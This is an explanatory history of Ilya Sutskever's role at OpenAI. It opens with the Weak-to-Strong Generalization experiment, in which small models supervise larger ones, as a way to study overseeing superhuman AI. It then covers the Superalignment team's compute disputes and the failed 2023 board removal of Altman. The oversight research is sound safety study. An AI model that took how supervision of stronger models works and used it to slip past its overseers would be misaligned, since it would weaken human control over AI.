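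### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

In December 2023 the team published its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Nobody could yet test people supervising a superhuman AI, so the team had a small model supervise a larger one instead. They hoped that the larger model already understood the task from pretraining, so that even flawed supervision would bring out that knowledge.

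They trained the small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, inevitably with some mistakes. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. The result is a fraction called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

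Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%. PGR is then (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached 90% would score 1.

| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, including sentiment and ethics | Over 20% with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels |
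| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each labelling examples for the next larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the answers without the ratings |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, even though their training also rewarded them for copying the supervisors' mistakes. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks. The confidence method worked especially well when the two models differed greatly in size. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

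The results were worst on the task closest to real alignment work, which was training the kind of model companies use to predict people's preferences when they train chatbots. The student recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this task. The confidence method made little difference or did harm on some language tasks, and the chain of models didn't help with preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly for superhuman models, and that their own methods were proofs of concept rather than something to deploy.

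They gave two reasons why even these results might be too optimistic. First, future models trained on human writing may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had trouble imitating the small models' mistakes. Second, the large models had probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining. No such examples exist for superhuman knowledge, so it might be harder to bring out. To test the second worry, the researchers used AlexNet, Sutskever's 2012 network, to supervise a newer image model that had never seen labelled pictures. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

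Other researchers have since studied the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how much a student can improve on its teacher, and warns that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

Sutskever's contribution to the experiment was probably more strategic than practical, since he and Leike are the only two of the paper's twelve authors not listed as primary. In May of that year, he had also co-written a paper on using language models to explain individual units inside other language models, so his interest in alignment research slightly predates the team.

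### Did the compute arrive?

Sutskever's safety work apparently did not change OpenAI's priorities. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI allocated compute every quarter and let teams ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's extra requests. The sources said that McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

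All of these sources were anonymous, and people close to a research team may well think it deserved more compute. The promise was also vague. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases, and set no yearly schedule. One source said the team never learned whether to expect 5% a year or perhaps 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI had not technically broken its promise by the following spring. But Leike, who was well placed to know, said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute."

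Sutskever led the team for only about four and a half months before the attempt to remove Altman. Some reports said he kept leading it remotely after that, but Kahn's sources said he no longer had access to its work or helped direct it. They described him as the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's compute. Five said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, which would fit that description. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case even Sutskever had not been able to solve it.

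Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial," in a message that Fortune (2024) reproduced. At the time, employees who left OpenAI risked losing their equity if they criticised it, so his praise is weak evidence of what he thought. Leike resigned the same week and wrote on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI then closed the team, which had included about 25 people, and moved the remaining members to other work.

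Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to focus on testing the models OpenAI was developing and put less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. This was nearly the opposite of what Sutskever and Leike had proposed ten months earlier.

Hinton, Sutskever's former supervisor, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted to spend significant resources on safety, while people like Altman, who were interested in profits, had not. Hinton never worked at OpenAI, and the division was probably less clear than he suggested, since Altman's company did promise the 20% of compute. It is hard to imagine OpenAI promising that much to a team without its chief scientist leading it. But Sutskever secured the promise more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, and the company did not keep it once he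 lost influence, if it ever had.

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term," according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. This long-term focus may partly explain why the team did so badly. It was working on a problem that might be years away, and every quarter it had to compete for GPUs with models that OpenAI could sell much sooner.

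## What did Sutskever do on the board, and why did the attempt to remove Altman fail?

Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board, and on 17 November 2023 he and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Less than two weeks later, Altman was running OpenAI again and Sutskever had lost his board seat.

### The board and its powers

Altman had planned for Sutskever to join him and Musk on OpenAI's first board, but the only board members named in the launch announcement were the co-chairs, Altman and Musk. It is unclear exactly when Sutskever's term began, but he was a director by March 2019, when OpenAI listed its board in the announcement of its for-profit arm.

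Investors in that arm could earn only a capped return, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it, so in principle the directors could put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. They could dismiss the chief executive. In an October 2022 message to Musk that OpenAI later published, Altman wrote that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety." But the directors could not stop employees from resigning, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers.

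The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, which brought it down to six.

| Director | Main job in November 2023 | Part in the removal | Seat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his job and his seat | Returned in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Absent from the meeting; lost his seat | None |
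| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted for it | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted for it | Kept it |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | Voted for it | None |
| Tasha McCauley | Scientist at the Rand Corporation, a research institute | Voted for it | None |

The three independent directors made up only half the board. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for the removal, so it needed Sutskever's vote.

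### The letter of September 2017

Sutskever had worried about who would control AGI since at least the 2017 talks on creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive. On 13 September he proposed appointing four directors himself, with three seats for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to perhaps 16 people.

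A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts." Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," even if he didn't want it now. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual.

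They praised Altman for standing his ground against Musk when they had not, but told him they hadn't been able to "fully trust your judgments" because they didn't understand what he was ultimately trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money within two or three years distract them from the question of control.

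Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

OpenAI published the letter in December 2024 to help its case against Musk, which gave it a reason to choose the text selectively. However, the copy from the court case, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, contains the same criticisms of both men. Sutskever therefore doubted Altman's motives at least six years before the removal, although he did not accuse Altman of lying in 2017.

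By October 2025 he sounded more resigned. He said in his deposition that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be very good at handling power, and that it would be "like choosing between different politicians." He thought a saint would find it very hard to get the job.

### The memo

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which is public only in excerpts. He resisted calling this "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened when board members left in 2023.

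Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes Sutskever as collecting evidence for the board throughout that year. The deposition suggests a looser process. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Sutskever then talked to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

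Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. A lawyer later asked him what action he had thought appropriate, and he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

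Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati, the chief technology officer, as did many of the claims. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Murati also told him that Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Sutskever did not check these stories with Lightcap or Brockman, and said that asking Brockman "didn't occur to me." In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several people, including McGrew, but he never discussed with the directors whether any of them had.

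One episode shows both the weakness of this method and why the memo can't simply be dismissed. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a colleague thought GPT-4 Turbo needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board before release. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had wanted it to be. But according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati later testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review, and that she did not think he was telling the truth.

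Murati also supported the memo's broader charge. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Sutskever's claims were second-hand, but Murati had first-hand knowledge of at least some of them and was willing to repeat them in court.

### The disputes over research

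Two of the complaints in the memo concerned Sutskever's own position. One, under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya," was about Amodei's bid to run all of OpenAI's research. Sutskever wrote that Amodei had also wanted Brockman fired. He felt that the demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Amodei had left OpenAI nearly three years before Sutskever wrote the memo.

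The other dispute arose shortly before the removal, when OpenAI promoted Pachocki to director of research. He had previously ranked below Sutskever and now ranked alongside him, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a New York Times report, which Deccan Herald published as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*.

In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "pitting Jakub against Ilya" and of lying in the process. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub conflicting things. The lawyer asked whether he had seen that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected and threatened to end the questioning, and Sutskever didn't answer.

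This charge is hard to judge without knowing what Altman told each of them. A chief executive may have good reasons to want two strong research leaders, or to put off choosing between them. But if Altman gave them incompatible assurances, Sutskever had a legitimate complaint, because he couldn't know how much of OpenAI's research he still led.

### Five days in November

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel on 17 November, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Hao's book, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志. The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and made Murati interim chief executive.

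Brockman quit that evening, and three senior researchers soon followed: Pachocki, Aleksander Madry, and Sidor, who had helped lead the Dota project. Sutskever had badly misjudged how his colleagues would react. He testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way."

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he definitely did not think so that week.

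That weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, the rival that Amodei had co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

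The only reason Sutskever gave for opposing the merger was that he didn't want it. But the merger would presumably have given Amodei authority over OpenAI's research, which Sutskever thought Altman should have refused to give Amodei years earlier.

Meanwhile Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview with Murati. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

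On 20 November he said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the removal. Although he was still a board member, he also threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. He called this a "Hail Mary," a last desperate attempt (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*). He denied having worried about his shares that Saturday. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman.

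### Why the removal did not last

Sutskever's change of mind weakened the other directors' position, but they kept their majority. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four members remained, and the three independent directors could still have outvoted him. They gave way because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave and had somewhere to go. Fortune reported that investors led by Microsoft were also pushing for Altman's return. Musk's 2017 argument that the ability to leave was a great power turned out to be partly right, at least when almost everyone was prepared to leave together.

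The directors made their position worse by moving so fast. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters." He also said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned in December 2023, reached similar conclusions about the process. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the main people affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

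The four directors were not close allies either. Sutskever did not often deal with Toner or McCauley in 2023. That October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea at least once. Weeks later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

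The directors' most serious mistake was probably relying on Murati's evidence without making sure of her support. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. She could believe that Altman was sometimes deceptive and still think that removing him this way was worse, but the directors needed to find out her view before they voted.

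### Safety, honesty or rivalry

According to a message to staff the next morning, safety practices were not the cause of Altman's removal, and WilmerHale found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had motivated the board. Early press reports had explained the removal largely as a dispute over safety. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told the New York Times that he increasingly saw OpenAI's technology as dangerous and thought Altman was paying too little attention to the risk, which is plausible given Sutskever's work on the Superalignment team.

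WilmerHale's finding deserves some caution. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, and the committee overseeing the review consisted of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who then backed Altman. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The finding also concerns the board's reasons, so it does not settle what Sutskever himself cared about most. At the trial, Reuters reported, he called Altman's behaviour "not conducive to any grand goal," and he counted building AGI safely among such goals. He seems to have cared about honesty partly out of concern for safety.

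The evidence that honesty and management were the main issue is much stronger. It includes Murati's sworn account and the memo, which Sutskever wrote before he faced any lawsuit. Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause. WilmerHale also attributed the removal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

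ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," referred to "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board handled his dismissal. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that."

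Rivalry over research was probably one of Sutskever's motives. Two people told the New York Times that he objected to what he saw as his diminished role, and the section of the memo about Pachocki supports their account. But he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so Pachocki's promotion a few weeks earlier can't have been the original reason, though it may have made him more willing to act when the votes were available. Rivalry also can't explain why the independent directors agreed with him, since none of them was competing to lead OpenAI's research.

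### Sutskever's interest in the case

Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November. In his deposition, he had followed his lawyer's instruction not to say how much the stake was worth, and had said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

This gave him a reason to want Musk to lose, so his remarks that helped OpenAI deserve somewhat less weight. ABC7 News quotes one of them: "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." His criticism of Altman is somewhat more credible because he gave that testimony even though it helped Musk.

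The trial did not settle who was right about Altman. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury decided in two hours that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk promised to appeal.

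### Pachocki succeeds Sutskever

After returning as chief executive, Altman wrote in a message to staff, which OpenAI published, that he felt "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI. He said he would work on the research plan with Murati. He named 17 people in the leadership team, including Leike and McGrew, but not Sutskever. He also thanked Pachocki, Sidor and Madry for coming back to "move us and our research forward."

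Sutskever remained chief scientist for almost six months after the failed removal, but apparently did little of the job. Semafor cited reports that he had not been seen in the office since then and that Pachocki had taken over his responsibilities. On 14 May 2024, OpenAI officially replaced him with Pachocki. Altman called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, used almost the same words for Pachocki. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence that year and later testified that he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company.
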